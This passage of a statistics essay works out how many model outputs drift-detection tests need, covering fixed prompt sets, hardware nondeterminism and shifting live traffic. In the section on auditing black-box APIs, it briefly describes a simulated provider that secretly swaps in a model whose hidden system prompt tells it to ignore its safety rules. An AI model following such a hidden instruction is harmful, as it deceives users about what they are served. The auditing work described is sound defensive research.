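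The t-test has the advantage here because an average uses the exact size of every score, and for a bell curve it contains all the sample's information about the centre. D depends only on the share of each sample at or below a single score. Its critical value is also higher because it has to allow for chance gaps at every other score.

The Wilcoxon test also detects shifts better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as simulations by Curry and colleagues show. The Wilcoxon test uses only the order of the scores, yet in large samples of normally distributed scores it needs about 5 percent more data than the t-test.

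The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is at a disadvantage in small samples partly because its p-value changes in jumps, which keep the false-alarm rate below the nominal 5 percent. Bubeliny (2011) reports an actual rate of 3.9 percent for 50 scores on each side in *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. According to *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020), raising the false-alarm rate to its intended level gives the test substantially more power in small samples.

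Jurečková and Kalina (2012), in *Nonparametric multivariate rank tests and their unbiasedness*, show that this handicap shrinks as samples grow. They simulated a weak change that raised scores, and made it weaker in larger samples so that it stayed about equally hard to detect. With 30 scores per sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent and a power of 15.5 percent, while the Wilcoxon test had a power of 21.4 percent. With 1,000 scores per sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent and a power of 19.3 percent, while the Wilcoxon test had a power of 21.8 percent. The remaining difference is a real disadvantage, because the Wilcoxon test is the most powerful rank-based test for this type of change.

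The t-test needs fewer outputs than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when scores follow a bell curve, but not when they follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. Because more scores lie close to the centre, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations produces a true gap of 0.068, compared with 0.040 for the bell curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then reaches 80 percent power with at most 1,360 outputs per sample, while the t-test needs about 1,570. Response lengths often include a few extremely long answers, so the t-test may not have much of an advantage in practice.

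The t-test compares averages, so it can miss a change in the shape of a distribution. Suppose an update raises the standard deviation of response length by half but leaves the average unchanged. The t-test will raise an alarm only about 5 percent of the time, no matter how much data the monitor collects. If the lengths follow a bell curve before and after the update, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.097, and about 680 outputs per sample guarantee the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test 80 percent power.

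The Wilcoxon test has the same weakness. *Two-sample Bayesian nonparametric goodness-of-fit test* (2014) compared tests on five pairs of distributions and found the Wilcoxon test useful on only two: a bell curve that had shifted sideways and exponential distributions with different averages. The other three included a bell curve whose spread had changed and one that had split into two humps.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to many kinds of change, but it can need more outputs than a test designed for one kind. If someone knew in advance that only the spread would change and that the scores followed a bell curve, a test that compares the two variances would need only about 50 outputs per sample instead of several hundred. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a reasonable choice when nobody knows what form the change will take.

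### When only a few outputs change

All the shifts so far affected every output. Many updates alter only some answers, such as those on one topic or in one language. Suppose that a share ε of the outputs now comes from a new distribution, and that the gap between the new distribution and the old one is g. The unchanged outputs contribute nothing to the difference, so the true gap is

Δ = ε · g.

It reaches its upper limit, ε, only when the changed outputs are completely separated from the old ones (g = 1), for example when every changed answer is longer than any answer the old model gave. The table gives the number of outputs needed in each sample as a range, from the approximate figure to the guaranteed one. The last column uses a gap of 0.365, which Dima and colleagues measured between the perplexities of two successive OpenAI models.

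| Share of outputs changed | Completely separated (g = 1) | Partly overlapping (g = 0.365) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 to 630 | 2,800 to 4,800 |
| 5% | 1,500 to 2,500 | 11,000 to 19,000 |
| 1% | 37,000 to 63,000 | 277,000 to 475,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 to 6.3 million | 28 to 47 million |

When the share of affected outputs shrinks tenfold, the required sample grows a hundredfold. If only 1 percent of outputs are affected, even a change as drastic as swapping in a different model could take several hundred thousand outputs to detect.

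Testing the affected outputs separately requires far fewer outputs. Suppose the affected 1 percent are all answers to coding questions. Compared only with earlier coding answers, they differ by the full gap of 0.365, so 28 to 48 of them per sample would be enough. A monitor would have to collect about 4,800 outputs to get 48 coding answers, still far fewer than 277,000. However, this only works if the monitor already groups outputs by topic.

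If a change introduces a recognisable new behaviour, searching the outputs for it takes even less data. Suppose the old model never inserted advertisements into its answers and the updated one does so in 0.1 percent of them. The probability of finding at least one advertisement in 3,000 outputs is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need millions of outputs in each sample to detect the same change.

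The search works because a single example is enough evidence of a change when the behaviour never occurred before. The searcher needs to know what to look for and to have a detector that almost never mistakes ordinary text for an advertisement. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary answers would produce about as many false hits as real ones.

Counting remains efficient even when the behaviour isn't new. If its rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, comparing the two rates takes about 7,800 outputs per sample for 80 percent power. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need around 900,000 per sample, because the true cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.002.

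### Changes among the highest and lowest scores

Rare changes are hard to detect partly because they often affect the extremes of the distribution, where the test is least sensitive. The test uses the same critical value at every score, even though random variation is smaller at the extremes. With two samples of 1,000 outputs from an unchanged model, the difference between the samples' shares of outputs below the median score has a standard deviation of 0.022. At the score that only 1 percent of outputs exceed, the standard deviation is 0.0044. The critical value of 0.061 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median and nearly 14 at the extreme.

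Suppose the share of responses longer than 2,000 words rises from 1 to 4 percent while the other responses keep the same mix of lengths. The true gap between the two distributions is 0.03, half the critical value for samples of 1,000, so the test would usually miss the change. Detecting it would take roughly 4,000 outputs per sample, or about 420 if we compared only the rates of long responses.

Ćmiel, Inglot and Ledwina (2019), in *Intermediate efficiency of some weighted goodness-of-fit statistics*, compare the standard test with versions that divide the gap at each score by the noise expected there. They test a single sample against a known distribution, and measure efficiency by how many observations each test needs to reach the same power. One weighted version, which leaves out the most extreme scores, was at least as efficient as the standard test whenever the change did not move too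 much of the distribution to the ends.

Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, studied a current sample in which a small share ε of the scores had shifted upwards and the rest had stayed the same. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n as the samples grow, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wilcoxon tests both end up with no power, however far the affected scores have moved.

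With 10,000 outputs per sample, 1/√n is 1 percent. Suppose that 30 of the 10,000 current responses are longer than every response in the reference sample. They add at most 0.003 to the observed gap, far below the critical value of 0.019. Sorting all the responses by length would still reveal the change, because if the model had not changed, the probability that the 30 longest would all come from the current sample is about one in a billion.

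Huang analyses a test based on this idea, which counts the scores in the current sample that are higher than every reference score. The paper also shows that higher criticism, a weighted test, can detect sparse changes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't. For the bell-curve-like distributions in the paper, higher criticism can detect any change in large samples that is large enough for some test to detect.

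### Collecting a larger reference sample

The two samples don't have to be the same size. A monitor can collect one large reference sample and compare it with a smaller current sample at each check. With n reference scores and m current scores, both the critical value and the largest possible noise at x are proportional to √(1/n + 1/m). If two equal samples of N would be enough, any other pair gives the same result as long as

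1/n + 1/m = 2/N.

As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and m approaches N/2, so a very large reference sample nearly halves the number of current outputs needed. The table shows this for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, using the approximate figures.

| Reference outputs | Current outputs needed at each check |
|---|---|
| 2,320 | 2,320 |
| 5,000 | 1,510 |
| 10,000 | 1,310 |
| 100,000 | 1,170 |
| Unlimited | 1,160 |

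Most of the reduction comes from the first 10,000 reference outputs. For a single comparison, two samples of equal size require the fewest outputs in total, so a large reference sample lowers the total only if the monitor reuses it. The monitor must also collect it before the change, because the old version may be unavailable afterwards.

As the number of reference scores grows without limit, the reference distribution becomes known exactly, which is the case Massey analysed. The number of new scores that guarantees 80 percent power is then 3.16/Δ². In one of his examples, 47 scores give at least an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 at the 5 percent level. In another, 400 scores give at least a 77 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 at the 1 percent level.

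Massey also compared the test with the chi-square test, which sorts scores into bins and compares the number in each bin with the number expected. With 250 scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had at least an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.086, while the chi-square test needed about 950 scores to guarantee the same chance. These figures don't establish his suggestion that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test might always be more powerful, because they compare guaranteed minimums and measure each change by the largest gap, which is the quantity the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses. For the rise in responses longer than 2,000 words, a chi-square test with one bin for those responses would do far better.

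Unequal sample sizes also affect the accuracy of the large-sample formula. Wei and Dudley checked every pair of different sample sizes from 101 to 200. Wherever the result might be significant at the 5 percent level, the formula's p-value was at least 5 percent larger than the exact one. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent therefore has a true rate below 4.8 percent, which slightly reduces its power.

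Enlarging the reference sample can sometimes reduce the test's power. Gordon and Klebanov (2010), in *On a paradoxical property of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov two-sample test*, prove this for a change that pulls the most extreme scores inwards. Suppose a monitor compares 1,000 current scores with an enormous reference sample, so that the critical value is 0.043. In their example, the lowest 4.3 percent of scores move into the upper half of the range they used to occupy, and the highest 4.3 percent move into the lower half of theirs. Any current sample that is within 0.043 of the new distribution is then also within 0.043 of the old one. The test therefore raises an alarm less often than it would if nothing had changed, and statisticians call such a test biased against the change.

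Bubeliny proves that bias can also occur when the sample sizes are nearly equal, but only at extremely strict alarm levels. For samples of 10 and 11, the level in his proof is about 0.0006 percent. He also simulated the same kind of change at the 5 percent level, with samples of 10 to 101 scores, and found no bias. This is only weak evidence against bias, because some of the simulated changes were so large that the test detected them more than 90 percent of the time, and the simulations did not include Gordon and Klebanov's example.

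The paradox is still unlikely to matter much in monitoring. The true gap in Gordon and Klebanov's example is half the critical value, and it affects only the extremes, where the test is weakest. Two equal samples of 1,000 would rarely detect it either.

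## Testing on a fixed set of prompts

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that only the model can differ between the reference sample and the current one. In practice, users' requests also change, which can cause false alarms. To keep requests constant, a monitor can send the model a fixed prompt set, which contains the same prompts in the same proportions at every check. Any lasting difference between the samples must then come from the model or the system that serves it.

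When both samples use the same prompts, the standard critical value is too high, so the monitor misses small changes that are detectable from the same data.

### What still varies when the prompts do not

Most of the remaining variation comes from random sampling, which the test allows for. Some variation persists at temperature zero because computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic, the order of addition depends partly on how many requests are in the batch, and so on how busy the server is.

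The researchers sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City." With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial on a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

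In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still described deterministic serving as largely confined to debugging and verification. Newer systems try to reduce its overhead. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a constant size during text generation, and *Detent* (2026) fixes the information that the software uses to select kernels. But someone monitoring a model can't assume that the provider uses any of these systems, and batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only when the hardware type and software version stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real deployments often mix several types of GPU, and that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, other users' tokens can affect which subnetworks a token reaches.

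Hardware matters most at temperature zero. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the standard deviations were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

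With random sampling, the differences between set-ups were much smaller. They also shrank for all four models when the researchers averaged 64 runs per problem instead of 16, as expected if they came from chance rather than a lasting difference between machines. This is a good reason to monitor at the temperature users normally choose. At temperature zero, ten repeats on one server may all give the same answer, and all ten can change together if the provider moves the model to other hardware. A test that counts them as ten independent scores will overstate the evidence.

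The time of day may matter too. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term drift in the average score for each group of ten answers, but they attributed about 20 percent of the variance in these averages to daily and weekly rhythms. The combined rhythms swung by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

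I would not rely heavily on that result. An average of ten such marks has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone, while each rhythm had an amplitude of about 0.015. Tschisgale and Wulff found no peak at 24 hours, which they attribute to a daily pattern that varies by day of the week. The result also comes from only one problem and one model. Still, collecting both samples at the same hours, spread over the same days of the week, is a precaution that takes no extra effort.

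### Why the standard critical value is too high

Suppose a prompt set has two prompts, one asking for the capital of France, which always gets fewer than 100 words, and one asking for an essay, which always gets more. If a monitor draws 1,000 requests at random from an equal mix of the two, the share of answers under 100 words differs between two such samples with a standard deviation of 0.022. If the monitor instead sends each prompt exactly 500 times, the share is always one half, so the difference is always zero. The critical value, 0.061, still allows for the random variation that fixing the prompt counts has removed.

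The general case works in the same way. For any score x, let pₖ be the probability that an answer to prompt k scores at or below x, and let p be the average of the pₖ over all prompts. For a single output from a randomly chosen prompt, the variance of "at or below x" is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of the pₖ.

The variance in the model's outputs has two parts. The first comes from the model's randomness on a given prompt, and the second from differences between prompts. *Testing for Treatment Effect in Covariate-Adaptive Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020) splits the variance of patients' outcomes in the same way. When both samples contain the same prompts equally often, the second part is the same in both and cancels out of the difference between them.

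If the second part makes up a share ρ of the total, the standard deviation of the difference at x shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), but the critical value doesn't change. Relative to the actual noise, the constant in the critical value therefore rises from 1.358 to 1.358/√(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5 at every score, the constant is effectively 1.921, and the false-alarm rate is 2e^(−2 × 1.921²), or about 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

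ρ is the prompts' share of the variance in whether a score is at or below x, not of the variance in the scores themselves. If scores follow a bell curve and half of their variance comes from the prompts, ρ is only one third at the median, and the false-alarm rate is about 1 percent.

The monitor raises fewer false alarms but also misses more changes. The table gives the guaranteed power with 1,000 outputs per sample, for a true gap near the median. The fixed-prompt columns assume ρ = 0.5, so the corrected critical value is 0.043, which is the standard value multiplied by √0.5.

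| True gap | Random prompts, standard critical value | Fixed prompts, standard critical value | Fixed prompts, corrected critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8% | 3% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.07 | 66% | 72% | 96% |

With the standard critical value, using fixed prompts makes changes smaller than that value harder to detect and larger ones slightly easier. With the corrected value, it makes changes of every size easier to detect. The number of outputs needed is then proportional to 1 − ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, the guaranteed figure falls from 6.33/Δ² to 3.16/Δ² per sample.

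The same effect occurs in medical trials that balance the treatment and control groups on characteristics such as age. *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Procedures* (2018) simulated several balancing methods and found that the best-balanced designs had the fewest false alarms under the usual test and the most power once the test was corrected.

The cancellation happens only if both samples use the same prompts. A monitor that sends ten prompts 100 times each, then ten different prompts 100 times each the next month, will instead raise far too many false alarms. The two sets of prompts differ by chance, and the test treats each month's 1,000 responses as independent even though they come from only ten prompts.

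### The pooled test against two rivals

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu and colleagues compared a pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with two other methods on small open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They simulated a provider that answers some requests with an altered version of the model, and took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

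Each trial used 100 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt once to the model under test and 100 times to an unaltered reference copy, at a temperature of 0.5, and cut answers off at 30 tokens. Each answer's log-rank score measures how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were on average. The pooled test compared the 100 current scores with all 10,000 reference scores. The rank-based test used the same scores but ranked each current score only among the reference scores for the same prompt. The third method, a kernel test, compared the wording of the answers directly and used its 100 queries to get 10 answers to each of 10 prompts.

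The researchers estimated power from 500 trials at each share of substituted responses, from none to all. The area under the curve of power against that share is the average power over all shares, a single number between 0 and 1. A test that never raises an alarm below some share and always raises one above it scores 1 minus that share, so an area of 0.87 corresponds roughly to detecting substitution once it affects 13 percent of responses. A test that raises alarms at random 5 percent of the time scores 0.05.

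The first set of substitutes were quantized versions, with weights stored in 4 or 8 bits.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Kernel test | Pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

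No method reliably detected the 8-bit versions. On the 4-bit versions, the pooled test always performed worst of the methods, and for Gemma it almost never detected the substitution, even when all or nearly all responses came from the substitute.

The results were quite different when the altered model had a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore its safety rules. The pooled test scored between 0.854 and 0.873 in all six such cases, just behind the rank-based test (0.858 to 0.895) and ahead of the kernel test (0.753 to 0.816). That is about as high as the pooled test can score with this much data. With 100 current scores and 10,000 reference scores, the critical value is 0.137, so the test will usually miss even a substitute whose scores never overlap with the original's until it supplies about 13 percent of the responses.

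The most telling results come from running each unaltered model on two types of GPU and comparing the outputs. At a nominal 5 percent level, the pooled test flagged a change in 0.2 percent of trials for Llama, 0.4 percent for Mistral and none for Gemma. By the variance argument, we would expect rates like these if ρ is somewhere above 0.4, which is plausible for prompts as varied as WildChat's. Zhu and colleagues neither explain the low rates nor test this explanation. Ties may also contribute, because they make the standard test too conservative, and every answer made up entirely of the reference model's first-choice tokens gets the same log-rank score.

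In that check, the other two tests erred in the opposite direction, with alarm rates of 5.8 to 9.4 percent for the rank-based test and 8.4 to 14.2 percent for the kernel test. Either the change of GPU altered the outputs slightly, or the tests raise alarms slightly too often and some of their lead comes from that. The kernel test also flagged one provider's copy of Mistral in every trial, apparently over a trivial difference, because the provider dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent.

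### Correcting the test

One remedy is to use the permutation test described earlier but shuffle scores only within prompts. For each prompt, the monitor mixes the reference and current scores and randomly reassigns them to the two groups, keeping each group's original size. It then computes D for the new pooled samples and continues as before.

Every shuffled pair of samples contains each prompt as often as the real pair does, so the shuffled gaps vary only as much as the real gap would if the model had not changed. This makes it unnecessary to estimate ρ. When each side has one output per prompt, shuffling means tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap its two scores. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes the procedure this way for trials.

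*Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease* (2024) traces the idea of comparing matched pairs to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work of 1935, and warns that it can produce too many false positives if researchers form the pairs after seeing who received the treatment. A prompt list written in advance avoids this problem, but pairing today's user requests with similar ones from last month might not.

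The other remedy is to replace each score by its rank among the reference scores for the same prompt, as the rank-based test does:

1. Before any suspected change, collect m reference outputs for every prompt and store their scores.
2. At each check, send every prompt once and compute the score.
3. Count the prompt's reference scores that are lower than the new one (L) and those that are equal to it (T). Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and compute r = (L + U(T + 1))/(m + 1).
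4. If the model has not changed, the values of r are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Test them against that even spread.

The random number breaks ties fairly. Zhu and colleagues divide by m and leave out the added 1s, which hardly matters when m is 100. For step 4 they use the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, but the one-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also works, with a critical value of 1.358/√n for n prompts. Step 2 sends each prompt only once because any fluke in the stored scores would affect the ranks of all new outputs compared with them, so those ranks would not be independent. If prompts are sent more than once, the monitor can rank all of a prompt's scores together, old and new, and get the p-value by shuffling within prompts.

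A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a monitor sends each of two prompts three times before an update and three times after it, and records the length of each answer in words.

| Prompt | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 10, 11, 12 | 13, 14, 15 |
| Essay | 800, 810, 820 | 830, 840, 850 |

Every current answer is longer than every reference answer to the same prompt. Three methods give three very different verdicts on these twelve numbers.

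| Method | Observed gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the lengths, standard test | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Pool the lengths, shuffle within prompts | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Rank within prompts, then shuffle within prompts | 1.0 | 0.005 |

Shuffling within prompts corrects the p-value, but the observed gap still understates the change. Only one of the two prompts has answers near any given length, so even a complete separation on that prompt produces a gap of only one half in the pooled sample. With 100 prompts whose answers never overlapped in length, the gap would be one hundredth. Ranking the answers within each prompt puts all the prompts on one scale, so their shifts add up.

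The pooled test in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues therefore used a critical value that was too high and diluted gaps across prompts. The rank-based test fixed both problems but also used a different statistic, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Ranking can still miss changes that cancel out, such as slightly longer answers to half the prompts and slightly shorter ones to the other half. A monitor with several repeats per prompt can compute D separately for each prompt and average the values. Shuffling within prompts gives a valid p-value for that average as well.

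### More prompts or more repeats

If each check uses 1,000 outputs, a monitor could send 1,000 prompts once each, 100 prompts ten times each or 10 prompts 100 times each. If the outputs for each prompt are equally variable, the chance variation in the pooled sample is the same for all three designs, because it depends on the total number of outputs. However, the designs can detect different changes.

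Suppose an update completely changes the answers to 1 percent of the prompts users might send. The table shows how likely each design is to include at least one affected prompt, and whether a test on that prompt alone could raise an alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, a prompt raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 5 percent divided by the number of prompts. The figures assume equal numbers of reference and current outputs.

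| Design | Chance of including an affected prompt | Smallest p-value one prompt can give | Level it must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | Over 99.9% | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 63% | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 10% | Practically 0 | 0.005 |

The first design almost certainly includes affected prompts but can't detect them, because only about ten of its 1,000 outputs would change and the true gap between the pooled score distributions would be at most 0.01. The third design probably doesn't include an affected prompt, although it would detect one at once. The middle design is a sensible compromise for this kind of change. With 100 prompts, it needs at least eight repeats on each side for a single prompt to trigger an alarm by itself.

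When a change slightly affects nearly every answer, as quantization does, repeating a prompt adds no information that a new prompt wouldn't, so the query budget is better used on a wide range of prompts. The reference sample can still include many repeats per prompt because the monitor reuses it.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that uses a wide set of prompts without repeats. It runs about 100 pass-or-fail tests on 16 models, most of them daily, and a complete run costs about $50. Over two weeks in August 2026, the scores changed enough from day to day to alter the models' ranking, and the researchers suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

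Chance could explain much of that movement. A model that passes each of 100 tests with a probability of 72 percent has a daily score with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The real figure is lower, since models nearly always pass some tests and nearly always fail others. But the two leading models averaged 73 and 72 percent, so the lead would probably still switch between them often. Repeating each test several times would show which movements exceed the noise. An earlier trial in July is more suggestive of a real change, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score seemed to fall within days and OpenAI reported changes to the model on July 29.

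### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

Repeating the prompts more times can't reveal a change in behaviour that the prompts don't elicit. A test that uses only short English questions won't detect a decline in the model's Turkish, its handling of long documents or its use of software tools. Sending single questions in fresh sessions also can't expose a fault that appears only when someone resumes an old conversation. Zhu and colleagues cut every answer off at 30 tokens, so they could not have detected a model whose answers start well but become incoherent after that point.

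Drawing prompts at random from past user requests, with permission, covers a wider range of requests than writing them by hand, because it includes things nobody thought to test. The draw can also give extra weight to rare but important requests, such as medical questions. But the prompts become less representative as people find new uses for the model. Replacing them is safe only if the monitor first collects reference outputs for the new prompts and then compares each prompt's current outputs with its own reference outputs. If outputs for the new prompts are added only to the pooled current sample, shifts in user demand affect the comparison again, which the fixed set was meant to prevent.

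## Testing on live traffic, where users and requests keep changing

Live traffic includes requests that no fixed prompt set covers, and a busy service produces more of it in an hour than most monitoring teams could afford to generate. But users and their requests change, and the standard test can't distinguish those changes from a change in the model.

The critical value is correct only for i.i.d. scores. Live traffic breaks that assumption because the mix of requests changes, one user often accounts for many outputs, and outputs from the same minute or day resemble each other. Each can raise the false-alarm rate far above 5 percent.

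### When the mix of requests moves

Suppose that 30 percent of requests call for long answers and 70 percent for short ones, and that the gap between the two kinds of answer is 0.8. A week later, long-answer requests make up 35 percent. If A and B are the distribution functions for short and long answers, the overall function has gone from 0.70A + 0.30B to 0.65A + 0.35B. The difference is 0.05(A − B), so

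Δ = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04,

although the model treats every request exactly as before.

The test correctly detects a difference between the two distributions of scores here. The alarm is false only because the monitor is meant to detect changes in the model. Since the difference is real, collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. The table's figures are for a case in which 90 percent of short answers and 10 percent of long ones fall below the length where the gap between the distributions is widest.

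| Outputs in each sample | Critical value | Minimum probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 17% |
| 2,500 | 0.038 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 99.9% |

A shift in the mix of requests can also hide a regression. If an update cuts some answers short in a week when requests for long answers become more common, the two effects on answer length partly cancel.

### How much real traffic moves

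Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.5 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. One general-purpose model's answers were 18 percent shorter on average in the afternoon than at midnight, even though the requests were 13 percent longer. In another workload, the highest average answer length of the day was 1.46 times the lowest. They found that answer lengths usually follow an exponential distribution, under which an 18 percent drop in the average gives a true gap of 0.073 and a ratio of 1.46 gives 0.14. With the smaller gap, a monitor that compared 1,000 midnight outputs with 1,000 afternoon ones would raise an alarm at least 70 percent of the time.

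The share of any one kind of request can be fairly steady. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) describes a 24-hour record in which requests with very long inputs varied between about 4 and 8 percent of arrivals. That shift alone can produce a true gap of at most 0.04 between the two output distributions, but with 10,000 outputs per sample, a gap of 0.02 is enough to make an alarm likely.

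Weekends bring larger shifts. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June Economic Index that personal conversations made up about 35 percent of Claude chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. With a shift of nearly 15 points and 10,000 outputs in each sample, a gap of only 0.13 between the score distributions of personal and other conversations is enough to make an alarm more likely than not. The gap in length may well be larger, since 25 percent of personal conversations produced explanations, compared with 9 percent of work ones. The typical work explanation also used about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation.

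The mix of requests and the length of answers can change greatly over months. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from roughly 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent late in the year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Programming's share of requests was probably smaller than its share of tokens, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. The average answer grew from about 150 to 400 tokens, mostly because of reasoning tokens. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), which followed 6.1 billion requests on another platform from April 2025 to April 2026, found that the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100.

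Both platforms serve many models, and part of each trend comes from users switching between models, so a monitor on a single model might measure less drift. But drift has no general direction that a monitor could subtract.

In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace with customers around the world. They saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, and answer lengths were similar across ten kinds of task, mostly below 300 tokens. A change in the mix of tasks would barely move the length distribution there, though it could still change a grader's marks. A company with users in one place is more likely to see a daily cycle. According to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students' use of a study assistant called Syntea peaked at around 11 in the morning, and was highest on Tuesdays and lowest on Sundays.

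### When one user supplies many outputs

Suppose that each user supplies k outputs, and let c be the correlation between two outputs from the same user, measured by whether each score is at or below a given value. The variance of a sample's share at or below that value then grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)c.

With 10 outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The noise is multiplied by √1.9, or about 1.38, while the critical value stays the same. Relative to the noise, the constant in the critical value falls from 1.358 to 0.985, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 29 percent. The table assumes that the correlation is the same at every score and that the two samples share no users.

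| Outputs per user | Correlation within users | Growth in variance | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.09 times | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 times | 29% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 times | 70% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 times | 31% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.9 times | Over 99% |

Adding more users doesn't lower the false-alarm rate, because the noise and the critical value shrink together. The rate rises if the test uses more outputs from the same users.

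The formula uses the average size of the group that a randomly chosen output belongs to, Σk²/Σk, where k is the number of outputs from each user. This can be much larger than the average number of outputs per user. If 900 users send 5 requests each and 100 users send 55 each, the average per user is 10, but Σk²/Σk is 32.5. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 4.15 and the false-alarm rate is about 77 percent.

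Real traffic is even more uneven. For one model, Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of 2,412 clients (people or applications) sent 90 percent of the requests. Over 48 hours, most of these heavy clients behaved consistently in everything except how many requests they sent. If the same clients appear in both samples in the same proportions, their habits affect both samples about equally, as prompts do in a fixed set. If a heavy client starts sending requests faster, the mix changes. Suppose a client with 20 percent of the traffic doubles its rate, and its answers differ from everyone else's by a gap of 0.5. Its share rises to 33 percent, and the true gap between the two samples' distributions is 0.067, enough to make an alarm likely with only 1,000 outputs per sample.

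Users' habits seem to last. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individual users changed little, but simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations across the service, mostly because new users behaved differently from the start. Taking both samples from the same users can therefore reduce drift, although the test then doesn't cover how the model serves new users.

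### When outputs resemble their neighbours in time

Successive values in live traffic can resemble each other, which statisticians call serial correlation, partly because some programs send requests in rapid succession. When Nixon and colleagues measured the time between a user's successive requests to the same model, about half of the intervals were under 0.1 seconds. A monitor that records 1,000 consecutive outputs may therefore capture long runs from a few programs.

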